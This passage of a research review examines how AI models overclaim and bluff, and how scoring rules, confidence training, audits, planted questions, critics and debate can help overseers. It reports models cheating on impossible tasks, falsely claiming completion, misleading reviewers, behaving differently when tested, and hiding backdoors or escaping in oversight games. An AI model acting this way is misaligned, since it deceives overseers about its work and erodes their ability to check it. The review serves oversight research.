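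A more optimistic argument is that developers can survive many failures and learn from each one, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, which is consistent with this. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that learning from failures works only when they become visible before they do serious damage. The disagreement is partly about whether dangerous models will first fail in small, obvious ways. Experience with flattery can't settle that, because a flattering model has no incentive to hide what it is doing.

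### Predictions that could fail

If the central claim is right, the gap between how good a model's work looks and how good it is should widen as checking takes more effort, even when the model and task difficulty stay the same. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same programming problems. One copy's raters would see full test results, while the other's would see only the code. New evaluators would then judge both copies' programs under identical conditions. If the evaluators overrate both copies' work equally, the prediction is wrong.

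Wen and colleagues came closest to this when they compared rewarding true correctness with rewarding an imitation of human judgement. Their results support the prediction only weakly, because the reading task had flaws and there were few programming evaluators. Greenblatt's experience can't separate the effect of tasks being hard to check from the effect of their being hard to do, because the tasks he found hard to check were often both. Difficulty clearly matters even when checking is easy. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. The developers knew that nobody could complete these tasks, so they could easily catch a false claim of success.

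Newer models should also improve faster at whatever their developers can easily check. Their reports should therefore become honest faster on work that is easy to check than on work that is hard to check, and the prediction fails if both improve at the same rate. The evidence so far is mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 roughly fits the prediction, since its cheating fell sharply while its overclaiming apparently did not. But Greenblatt notes that Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. That rate was similar to earlier models', even though this kind of cheating is easy to measure and he guesses that Anthropic was trying to reduce it.

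Suppose AI agents and human researchers each write fifty papers that get the same score in a one-hour review, and specialists then spend a week on each paper. If training leaves behind the mistakes reviewers miss, the specialists should find more new errors in the AI papers. Finding equally many in both would greatly weaken this argument. None of the experiments described so far makes this comparison. Wen and colleagues measured a rise in false positive rates, which fits the prediction, but they did not compare the model with human authors.

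Greenblatt's own forecast can be checked in April 2027. One outcome can't refute a 70% forecast, but if overselling is still common in ordinary software work by then, the case for relying on commercial pressure will look much weaker, because customers can eventually see whether software works. The signs so far are not encouraging, since misleading reports were still common in the file-review tests that Smyth and colleagues published in November 2026.

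His expectation about the hardest tasks is more difficult to test, since someone has to know when the work is bad. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Researchers can use tasks that are easy for specialists to judge but not for other people, and let the specialists supply the ground truth. Or they can give a model a research problem that people solved after the model's training data ended, and compare the two answers.

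## Scoring answers and confidence against outcomes

An evaluator who eventually learns the truth still has to decide what to reward. If a client pays only for right answers, consultants will guess when they don't know, and if the client fires them for every mistake, they will never commit to an answer. A better payment rule would make it most profitable for consultants to state how likely they think their answer is to be right.

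### Why squaring the error rewards honesty

Glenn Brier published such a rule for weather forecasts in 1950. If an adviser gives an answer a probability q, the Brier score is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong, and lower scores are better.

Take an adviser who believes that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If she says 60%, her score will be 0.16 or 0.36, and on average

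0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

If she says 100%, she scores 0 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.40. Retreating to 50% gives 0.25. For any true belief p, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty for misstating her uncertainty, and it is zero only when q = p. The second term comes from the uncertainty itself, so she can't avoid it. A rule that gives her the best expected score when q = p is called a proper scoring rule.

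The penalty has to be squared. If it were just the distance between forecast and outcome, she would lose 0.48 on average by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%. The students who preferred the extreme stockpicker may have judged roughly this way. The Brier score reverses the ranking of the earlier pair who always said 90% and 75%, giving the extreme adviser 0.21 and the moderate one 0.19. It also rewards advisers who can tell their good answers from their bad ones. Of the three invented advisers who each got six answers out of ten right, overconfident Anna scores 0.33, Boris 0.24 and Chloe 0.20.

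But the price of a small exaggeration is very low. Saying 70% instead of 60% costs 0.01, so even a slight taste for confidence can outweigh it. Suppose the evaluator adds a bonus of b times the stated confidence, and learns the outcome in only a share c of cases. The adviser then does best by saying

q = p + b/(2c),

up to a maximum of 100%. With a bonus of 0.1 and every outcome known, the adviser who believes 60% says 65%. If the evaluator learns one outcome in four, she says 80%, and at one in eight she claims certainty.

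### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on questions such as whether a government will fall by a certain date, and the organisers score them against what happened. The organisers don't need to understand the country's politics, but they have to wait until the date has passed, and they have to write questions that a public source will settle, which excludes promises of "long-term growth".

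*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) briefly summarises decades of research on human forecasting, which found that skill varies widely, that training can improve it and that some "superforecasters" consistently beat their peers. These findings don't show that scoring alone improves calibration, because people choose to enter forecasting tournaments and get practice and feedback along with their scores. To isolate the effect of scoring, organisers would have to give two random groups the same questions and feedback, and reward only one of them by Brier score. People may also be slow to respond to incentives, since Van Zant's advisers kept overclaiming after clients had punished them for it.

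A winner-take-all prize can undo the benefit of a proper score. Suppose three forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the best score wins the prize. If all three say 60%, each has a one in three chance of winning. If one says 100% instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Paying each forecaster according to their own score removes this incentive to exaggerate.

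Tournaments can't settle what the sales-office merger achieved, since organisers can score forecasts of whether profits will rise but not of why.

### Training a model on its stated confidence

With language models, researchers can train two copies of the same model on the same questions and change only the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One copy earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also had to state its confidence, q, and earned

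correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by choosing the answer with the highest p and reporting q = p, which earns p² on average. So it has no reason to give up accuracy for calibration. If the reward were for calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that some other proper scoring rules fail even when combined with a reward for being right. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average,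 which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

One training set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The other set contained 15,000 math problems. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps.

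| Training | Accuracy, same kind of task | Calibration error | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| HotpotQA: right or wrong only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| HotpotQA: confidence scored too | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 39 points | 47.8% | 45 points |
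| Mathematics: right or wrong only | 72.9% | 26 points | 52.5% | 49 points |
| Mathematics: confidence scored too | 72.7% | 10 points | 50.9% | 25 points |

Kalai and colleagues had argued that right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess, and this experiment tests that argument more directly than a comparison of benchmark scores does. On new tasks, ordinary training left models slightly worse calibrated than no training, while training that also scored confidence roughly halved the calibration error. Changing the reward also improved calibration far more than changing the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues told the conventionally trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before answering, its calibration error fell only from 37 points to 34.

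A model could reduce its calibration error just by lowering its confidence in everything, as Boris did. To rule this out, the researchers measured how often a model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The conventionally trained HotpotQA model did this 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the one trained on confidence did it 69% of the time. On new tasks, the rates were 50% and 68%. The second model's confidence therefore gave some information about which answers were right, but not much.

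This training avoids the effort of checking by using existing reference answers, but someone has to supply one for every question. The model also writes more, averaging 249 tokens per HotpotQA answer instead of 92. Telling it to skip the analysis of its uncertainty reduced the average to 113, and its calibration error was still only 9 points. Even a developer who cares only about accuracy has some reason to want calibrated confidence. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and took a vote, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave better accuracy than a simple majority.

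Later work has tried to remove the remaining conflict between accuracy and calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that rewarding both together can pull a model's training in opposing directions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) therefore trains the reasoning text separately from the confidence figure, and reports better calibration with equal or higher accuracy in models of up to 14 billion parameters from two families. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training made the model express low confidence in most of its wrong answers. The gains were uneven, and the model still gave some wrong answers with moderate confidence on one set of factual questions.

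### What a confidence figure can add

These methods assume that a model has some internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* concludes that this signal exists before this training, which mainly teaches the model to put it into words. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Researchers ranked answers by three measures of the model's confidence and reworded the least confident ones to sound unsure. This helped readers only slightly, and about as much as hedging every answer did, which suggests that the measures were poor at picking out the errors.

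The two findings are compatible, because the pessimistic one concerns measures taken from models that had not been trained on confidence. That finding is still a warning for developers who hope to fix bluffing by rewording answers. Even the trained HotpotQA model gave a wrong answer more confidence than a right one in nearly a third of pairs.

Asking for a model's confidence in a different way can reduce overconfidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had older models estimate how many of ten questions they could answer, separately from answering them. GPT-4o's calibration error on expert-level physics fell from 43 points to 21. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were up to 19.5% more confident in an answer to a school mathematics problem when it appeared as their own than when it appeared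 as the user's. A developer can use either method without knowing the right answers, but needs those answers to measure the remaining overconfidence.

### Events that are news to the model

A developer can score forecasts without waiting for the outcomes by using events that have already happened but that the model hasn't heard about. Chandak and colleagues generated about 52,000 training questions from news articles published up to April 2025, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give a short answer, usually a name or place, and a probability.

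The main difficulty is keeping the answers out of the model's input. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, even though the model that wrote them was instructed to avoid this. Training on the questions without removing these leaks made the forecasts worse. The researchers also avoided ordinary search engines, because publishers update old articles and search rankings can reflect later events.

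Chandak and colleagues found a weakness in Damani and colleagues' reward on hard questions. An answer with honestly stated confidence earns p² on average, where p is the chance of being right. Raising that chance from 0 to 5% therefore adds only 0.0025 to the expected reward, so the model rarely guessed. In about 40% of samples it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. Chandak and colleagues added another point for a right answer, which raised the average reward to p + p² and the value of the same 5% guess to 0.0525. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, accuracy improved, and the Brier score was no worse. A guess given with 5% confidence isn't a bluff, and it is more informative to the user than "Unknown".

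The final model's forecasts were competitive with those of much larger models on questions from May to August 2025. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also trained on real outcomes and found that performance improved throughout training, including on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

This method removes the delay only for short-term forecasts. If a model's knowledge ends a year ago, its ten-year forecasts can't be scored yet. Training an older model on older news would allow longer-term forecasts to be scored, but only the older model would become calibrated. Chandak and colleagues also left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

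### Benchmarks that take points away

Developers who don't train on confidence may still respond to a test that penalises errors. The best-known current example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer raises a model's score, a wrong one lowers it by the same amount, and declining leaves it unchanged, so the score runs from −100 to 100. In the terms Kalai and colleagues proposed, this scoring favours a model that answers whenever it is more than 50% sure.

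When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, leading models scored barely above 0. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place even though it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it didn't get right. Scores have since risen a lot. In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the harder version with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

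The published figures show that two of these models reach their scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 gets 68% of questions right, the highest accuracy of any model, so a score of 46 means it gets about 22% wrong and leaves only 10% without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to just 11% of the questions it doesn't get right. That implies it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, and doesn't fully answer the rest.

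| Points lost per error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 9 | −130 | about 18 |

The last row applies the penalty for a user who wants answers only when the model is at least 90% sure. This is a little unfair to both models, since neither was told about that penalty and each might otherwise have declined to answer more often. But the penalty determines which model scores higher, and Gemini 4 Carbon moves ahead only when an error loses at least about half a point.

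A model's score can rise even as it bluffs more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when unsure. Of the questions it didn't get right, the share it answered wrongly instead of declining rose by 14 points to 50%. Suppose one model gets 50 questions right, 18 wrong and declines 32, while its successor gets 60 right, 20 wrong and declines 20. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, the score rises from 32 to 40, though the share of missed questions that the model declines falls from 64% to 50%. Similarly, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed an earlier lead for Claude Fable 5 to its accuracy rather than to a low rate of false answers.

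The rate of false answers alone is no better as a target, because a model could bring it to zero by refusing every question. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

AA-Omniscience doesn't require models to state their confidence, so an answer given with 51% confidence counts the same as one given with certainty. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 private multiple-choice questions and gave a probability for each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the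 newest, which scored 0.367.

Both benchmarks spare users from checking facts themselves. They cost little to run, but someone has to write questions with short, settled answers, and most of the work agents do has no such answers.

### Judging advice after its consequences

Raters usually score advice as soon as they have read it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters first see what would probably happen to someone who followed the advice.

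Their main experiment used a shopping assistant that had the features and prices of three products. The customer had to ask the assistant for this information, such as which television had 8K resolution, and then bought one product or none. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and the judge, and simulated the outcomes. In one version it judged the assistant right after the conversation, and in the other it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement.

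When the judge gave immediate feedback, an assistant based on Llama 2 7B learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the value of its advice to customers fell to −0.71. When the judge gave feedback with hindsight instead, the rating was 0.41 and the value was 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of a newer assistant.

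| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers rated both assistants about equally before they knew the outcome, so their first ratings barely showed the difference. The benefit also carried over somewhat to a set of tests for false statements. The hindsight model, trained only on shopping, averaged 0.50 on these tests, compared with 0.43 for the model trained on immediate feedback and 0.44 for the original.

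The method reduces delay, but the simulation may be wrong. Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, provided the simulator is never given the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing from misleading statements. The researchers tested this by replacing the large simulator with the assistant's own, much weaker model. The value of the advice fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

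That reply works well for random mistakes. If a simulator reports the opposite of the true outcome 20% of the time, the average difference in reward between good and bad advice shrinks by 40%, but good advice still earns more. The reply doesn't work for consistent mistakes. If a simulator wrongly predicts that mergers raise profits, it will reward every consultant who recommends one, and extra data won't correct the error. The shopping task avoided this problem because the outcome depended on a feature already listed in a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect. To score an alignment plan or an economic strategy, the simulator would have to predict whether it would work, which the rater couldn't do.

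### Rare audits with a large penalty

The earlier calculation of how often a client must check suggests another approach, checking fewer answers much more thoroughly and raising the penalty for mistakes. If a specialist's audit costs fifty times as much as a quick look, auditing one answer in a hundred costs half as much as glancing at all of them. Unlike a hurried rater, the specialist also has expertise and enough time to find missing information.

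With the odds and rewards in the earlier example, auditing 1% of answers would deter bluffing only if the fine for a mistake were about 70 times what the consultant earns for a right answer. Few consultants could pay that, and honest ones might refuse the work, because even someone who is 95% sure of an answer would run a one in 2,000 risk of a ruinous fine.

A model has no savings to lose, so a developer can set the penalty at any size. The simplest method is to multiply the Brier-based reward for each audited answer by the inverse of the audit rate. If auditors check one answer in fifty, counting each audited reward fifty times gives the same incentive, on average, as checking every answer. But learning becomes erratic because the corrections are rare and large. When auditors choose 1% of answers at random, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no audited answer.

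The auditor must also pick answers to check at random, because checking confident answers less often, as people did in the weight experiment, would leave more bluffs unchecked.

These results concern incentives and don't show how a real model would respond to such training. Backus and Little caution that checking only whether an answer was right may not make experts admit ignorance. They suggest that other experts should manage experts who work on hard questions, as in the research labs that technology companies have built around academic economists. An expert auditor can also judge whether the evidence supported any answer at all.

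### Questions with no answer

A test-setter can get part of this benefit without an expert by planting questions that nobody could answer, since the test-setter only needs to know that the test-taker can't know the answer. A test-taker who bluffs on half of such questions has about one chance in a thousand of getting through ten of them without being caught. The planted questions have to be mixed with ordinary ones, because otherwise a test-taker could pass by always saying "I don't know".

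In ConfidenceBench, 50 of the 200 questions were meant to be unknowable. One asked for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Models usually gave a confidence of 25% on these questions, which is the chance of getting one right by guessing blindly among four options. The stronger models were right far more often than that, so some of the options must have been easier to guess than ffrench-Constant and colleagues intended.

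The models' candour here is encouraging, but each prompt made it easier by asking for a probability. Agents on long jobs don't get that reminder. OpenAI had already trained an earlier model to admit failure on impossible tasks, yet its GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on most of the reviews they left incomplete. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less on one test when the prompt said that the test measured behaviour.

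Planted questions should therefore look like ordinary work. Damani and colleagues took real questions and deleted the paragraphs that contained the evidence. A developer could test an agent in the same way by removing a file that the job requires and checking whether the final report mentions that it is missing. More generally, Backus and Little think that any feature of a problem that good experts are more likely to notice can help separate them from bad ones. A flaw planted in a dataset would be one such feature.

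Planted questions can't test whether a model recognises its own ignorance when an answer exists. Someone may admit that nobody knows the colour of the kiosk and still bluff about a drug interaction that any pharmacist could explain.

### Whether calibration carries over to work nobody can check

All of these remedies need some ground truth, even if it is only the knowledge that a question has no answer. They can help with the hardest work only if a model that learns to be honest about checkable questions stays honest on questions that can't be checked.

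Calibration learned on one task partly carries over to others. Scoring confidence in training on HotpotQA cut calibration error by more than nine tenths on that task and by a little over half on new ones, compared with right-or-wrong training. Damani and colleagues say the error on unfamiliar tasks is often still high. Chandak and colleagues found that training on news forecasts also improved calibration on factual, scientific and general-knowledge tests.

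But all those tests had an answer key, because measuring calibration requires one. The results therefore show that calibration transfers to new subjects, but not that it transfers to questions graders can't settle. That limit matters because developers also train models on raters' preferences, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. A Brier penalty can offset that pressure on checkable questions. Where nobody ever learns the outcome, c in the earlier formula is zero, so the incentive favours claiming certainty and any remaining honesty has to come from habit.

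In this training, the model states its confidence in a short answer as a number, and the reward depends on that number. A forty-page strategy contains hundreds of linked claims, and no one has scored those claims or the document's tone. A model could learn to give well-calibrated percentages when asked and still write overconfident reports.

A model's confidence can be checked for consistency even on questions that nobody can yet settle. If a model gives a 70% chance that a merger will raise profits and a 50% chance that it will lower them, at least one figure is too high, whatever happens. Damani and colleagues applied this test to questions with only one right answer by adding up the model's confidence in the different answers it gave. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, as they should be. On less familiar tasks they were too high, though closer to 100% than after ordinary training.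 Chandak and colleagues tested the consistency of forecasts about events as far ahead as 2028, and their training improved the results by 44% on one measure and 19% on another.

Consistency is a weak test, because a bluffer can pass it by giving a claim 95% and its opposite 5%. In a stronger test, developers would train a model's confidence only on questions with answer keys, then ask it for forecasts or research judgments whose truth nobody involved in the training knows. They would score its confidence against later events or the conclusions of specialists who work on the problem for weeks. If the model were no better calibrated than a copy trained only on whether its answers were right, developers would have little reason to trust its stated confidence on work they can't check.

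## Giving evaluators more evidence and AI help

Scoring answers against outcomes helps only if someone learns the outcome, and many evaluators have to decide long before that. They might judge better if they had the documents an answer is based on, more time to read them, or another AI model to point out mistakes.

### Sources, time, tools and experts

The simplest remedies are to give raters the source documents, a way to run any code and more time, for example by paying them by the hour, or to choose raters with relevant expertise. Few studies have measured these remedies directly. In the pronoun experiment described earlier, people with relevant training answered correctly about 12 percentage points more often than ordinary crowdworkers, so choosing the right raters can matter a lot. Access to the evidence alone seems to help less. Wen and colleagues' trained models misled people who could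 consult the story or run the code, though those people had only a few minutes to do so.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave evaluators much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes to check the answer. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

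After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but they still ended up right only about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer unread. The second group of recruits could earn a $15 bonus per correct answer, and they too became more confident in wrong answers.

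Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and one is false. Someone who checks three at random will miss the false one 70% of the time, and will then probably trust the answer more. Evaluators would do better to work out which claim the conclusion depends on and spend the 20 minutes checking it.

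GPT-4 wrote a list of things to look up for each question, and half of the freelancers received these lists. They did no better than the others (73% right compared with 74%). Experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Ten other people did the same task without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73% correct, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 freelancers. Two scored about 90% and 88%, better than any freelancer, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests letting evaluators do their own research before they see the model's answer, as a simple precaution.

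Evaluators can also question the model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and others, 2022) found that people who discussed hard questions with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That works only while people know things the model doesn't. In a new experiment on specialist questions, 192 people who could question GPT-3.5 were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

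### A second model that lists flaws

A developer can help raters by having a second model, called a critic, read the question and the first model's answer and list possible mistakes. The rater then checks the list and judges the answer. This helps because confirming a mistake is often easier than finding one. For example, a rater might never think to run a program on an empty file, but can do so in seconds once the critic has listed a crash on empty files as a possible mistake.

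Two early studies, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and others, 2022) and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and others, 2024), established the idea of using AI critics to help human evaluators. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critics helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models, but they also invented problems. Saunders and others found that larger models became better critics, though their own answers also became harder to criticise.

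False alarms matter most when mistakes are rare. Suppose a critic finds 80% of faulty programs and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones. If 200 programs out of 1,000 are faulty, it raises 160 real alarms and 80 false ones. If only 20 are faulty, it raises 16 real alarms and 98 false ones, so a rater who believes every objection will reject about six sound programs for each faulty one. As models improve, a critic's false alarm rate has to fall for it to stay as useful.

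Elasky and colleagues tested critics with five pairs of AI models. In each pair, the stronger model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and the weaker one judged whether the answers were right. The judge saw either the stronger model's defence of its answer or that defence together with the view of a critic that was free to agree with it.

In three of the five pairs, adding the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. The judges didn't need to be able to solve the problems themselves. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, but it could check whether an answer was inconsistent in the way the critic claimed. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Letting both sides reply changed 1% to 6% of verdicts, so a single critique may be enough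 if the aim is just to label an answer.

The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also checked less when they had a critic. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, and it tended to summarise what the two sides had said instead.

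Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but before relying on a critic, a developer can easily test whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks what it says. The judges here were AI models, so the figures don't measure how many errors a human rater would catch. A hurried rater could well behave like gpt-oss-20B and treat the critic's objection as one more opinion.

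### Two models that argue for opposite answers

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each model earns its reward by winning. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, which would give the model with the true answer an advantage.

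Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Suppose the company from the first section asks one consultant about merging its sales offices. If the lease on one office carries a large penalty for leaving early, a consultant who favours the merger can leave that out. In a debate, the opposing consultant would quote the penalty clause, and the company could check it in the lease.

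But neither consultant could quote anything that settles whether the merger would raise profits. Debate works best when the debaters can quote information that the judge lacks but can verify.

The early experiments fit this description. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and others (2024) let the debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and their accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive. A more persuasive single adviser made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often even when it argued for the wrong answer.

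*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and others, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller there, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer without help. Some of the benefit in the story experiments apparently came from retrieving evidence, not from better judgment.

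### People judging debates

Two newer experiments used human judges who already had opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. These judges decided whether claims were true, on topics such as how well homemade masks block viruses. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single adviser, and could cite reference sources.

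Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it. After hearing a single adviser, they were right 60.0% of the time, down from 61.4%. The adviser argued for the wrong answer in about half of the sessions. When it did, only 49.3% of the judges who had started with the right answer kept it.

The single adviser also left people badly calibrated. Their average Brier score was 0.335, compared with 0.231 after debates. They would have done better to ignore the adviser and say 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. Judges were overconfident even after debates.

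Debate's advantage depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The published figures imply that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 80% of the time, they would be right about 75% of the time, more often than after a debate. An adviser that is wrong half the time is a reasonable stand-in for a model trained purely to persuade, but it makes debate look better than a comparison with an ordinary, mostly accurate model would.

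Recchia and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method such as debate did better than people who heard a leading model argue for the answer it actually believed. In their own experiment with GPT-3.5, half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. This did not clearly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help when the model was wrong. Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison, in which the stronger model defended its own answer. The critic still helped in three pairs, although the judges weren't people.

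*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued from its own knowledge, without hidden documents. The debates covered little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, in turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after hearing a single adviser.

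This is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group had more room to improve, since it started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had recruited many people with mistaken beliefs about the topics. The two groups had only about 90 and 80 people, and by a rough calculation, the 9-point difference in their final accuracy is only slightly larger than its standard error. The rise within the debate group is more convincing, and suggests debate can help a judge who lacks background knowledge even when the debaters have no hidden text to quote.

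Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all the judges in that analysis. Combining the votes of several judges also seemed to help, but discussing the debate in a group added nothing.

AI judges benefited less consistently. When they had no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's almost unchanged and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. Developers can't assume that a debate will help an AI judge because it helps people.

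### When the overseer falls further behind

Most of these experiments measure one gap between a judge and a stronger model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the gap grows. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or judge an opponent, and rated each model in both roles with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is d points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

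1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

With equal ratings it wins half the time, and at 400 points behind it wins about one game in eleven.

A model's rating in a game may not rise as fast as its general ability. Debaters gained nothing from being more capable because their opponents were equally capable, while judges improved. In another game, one model hid a malicious function, or backdoor, in a program and another had to find it. Greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

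Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. A chain can make every step easier, but all of the steps have to succeed. Ten steps that each work 95% of the time give only a 60% chance of overall success. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, they estimated these chances:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
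|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape by a company's AI | 9.4% |

The chances fell further for stronger systems. Debate had by far the best chances, but even those would be alarmingly low if a failure meant releasing a dangerous model.

The favourable result for debate may not carry over to harder work. Recchia and colleagues object that the debated questions stayed equally difficult, so the more capable judges may have known more of the answers. People want stronger models for harder questions, which the judge is less likely to know the answers to. The debaters in these games also always opposed each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

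### AI reviewers that believe the write-up

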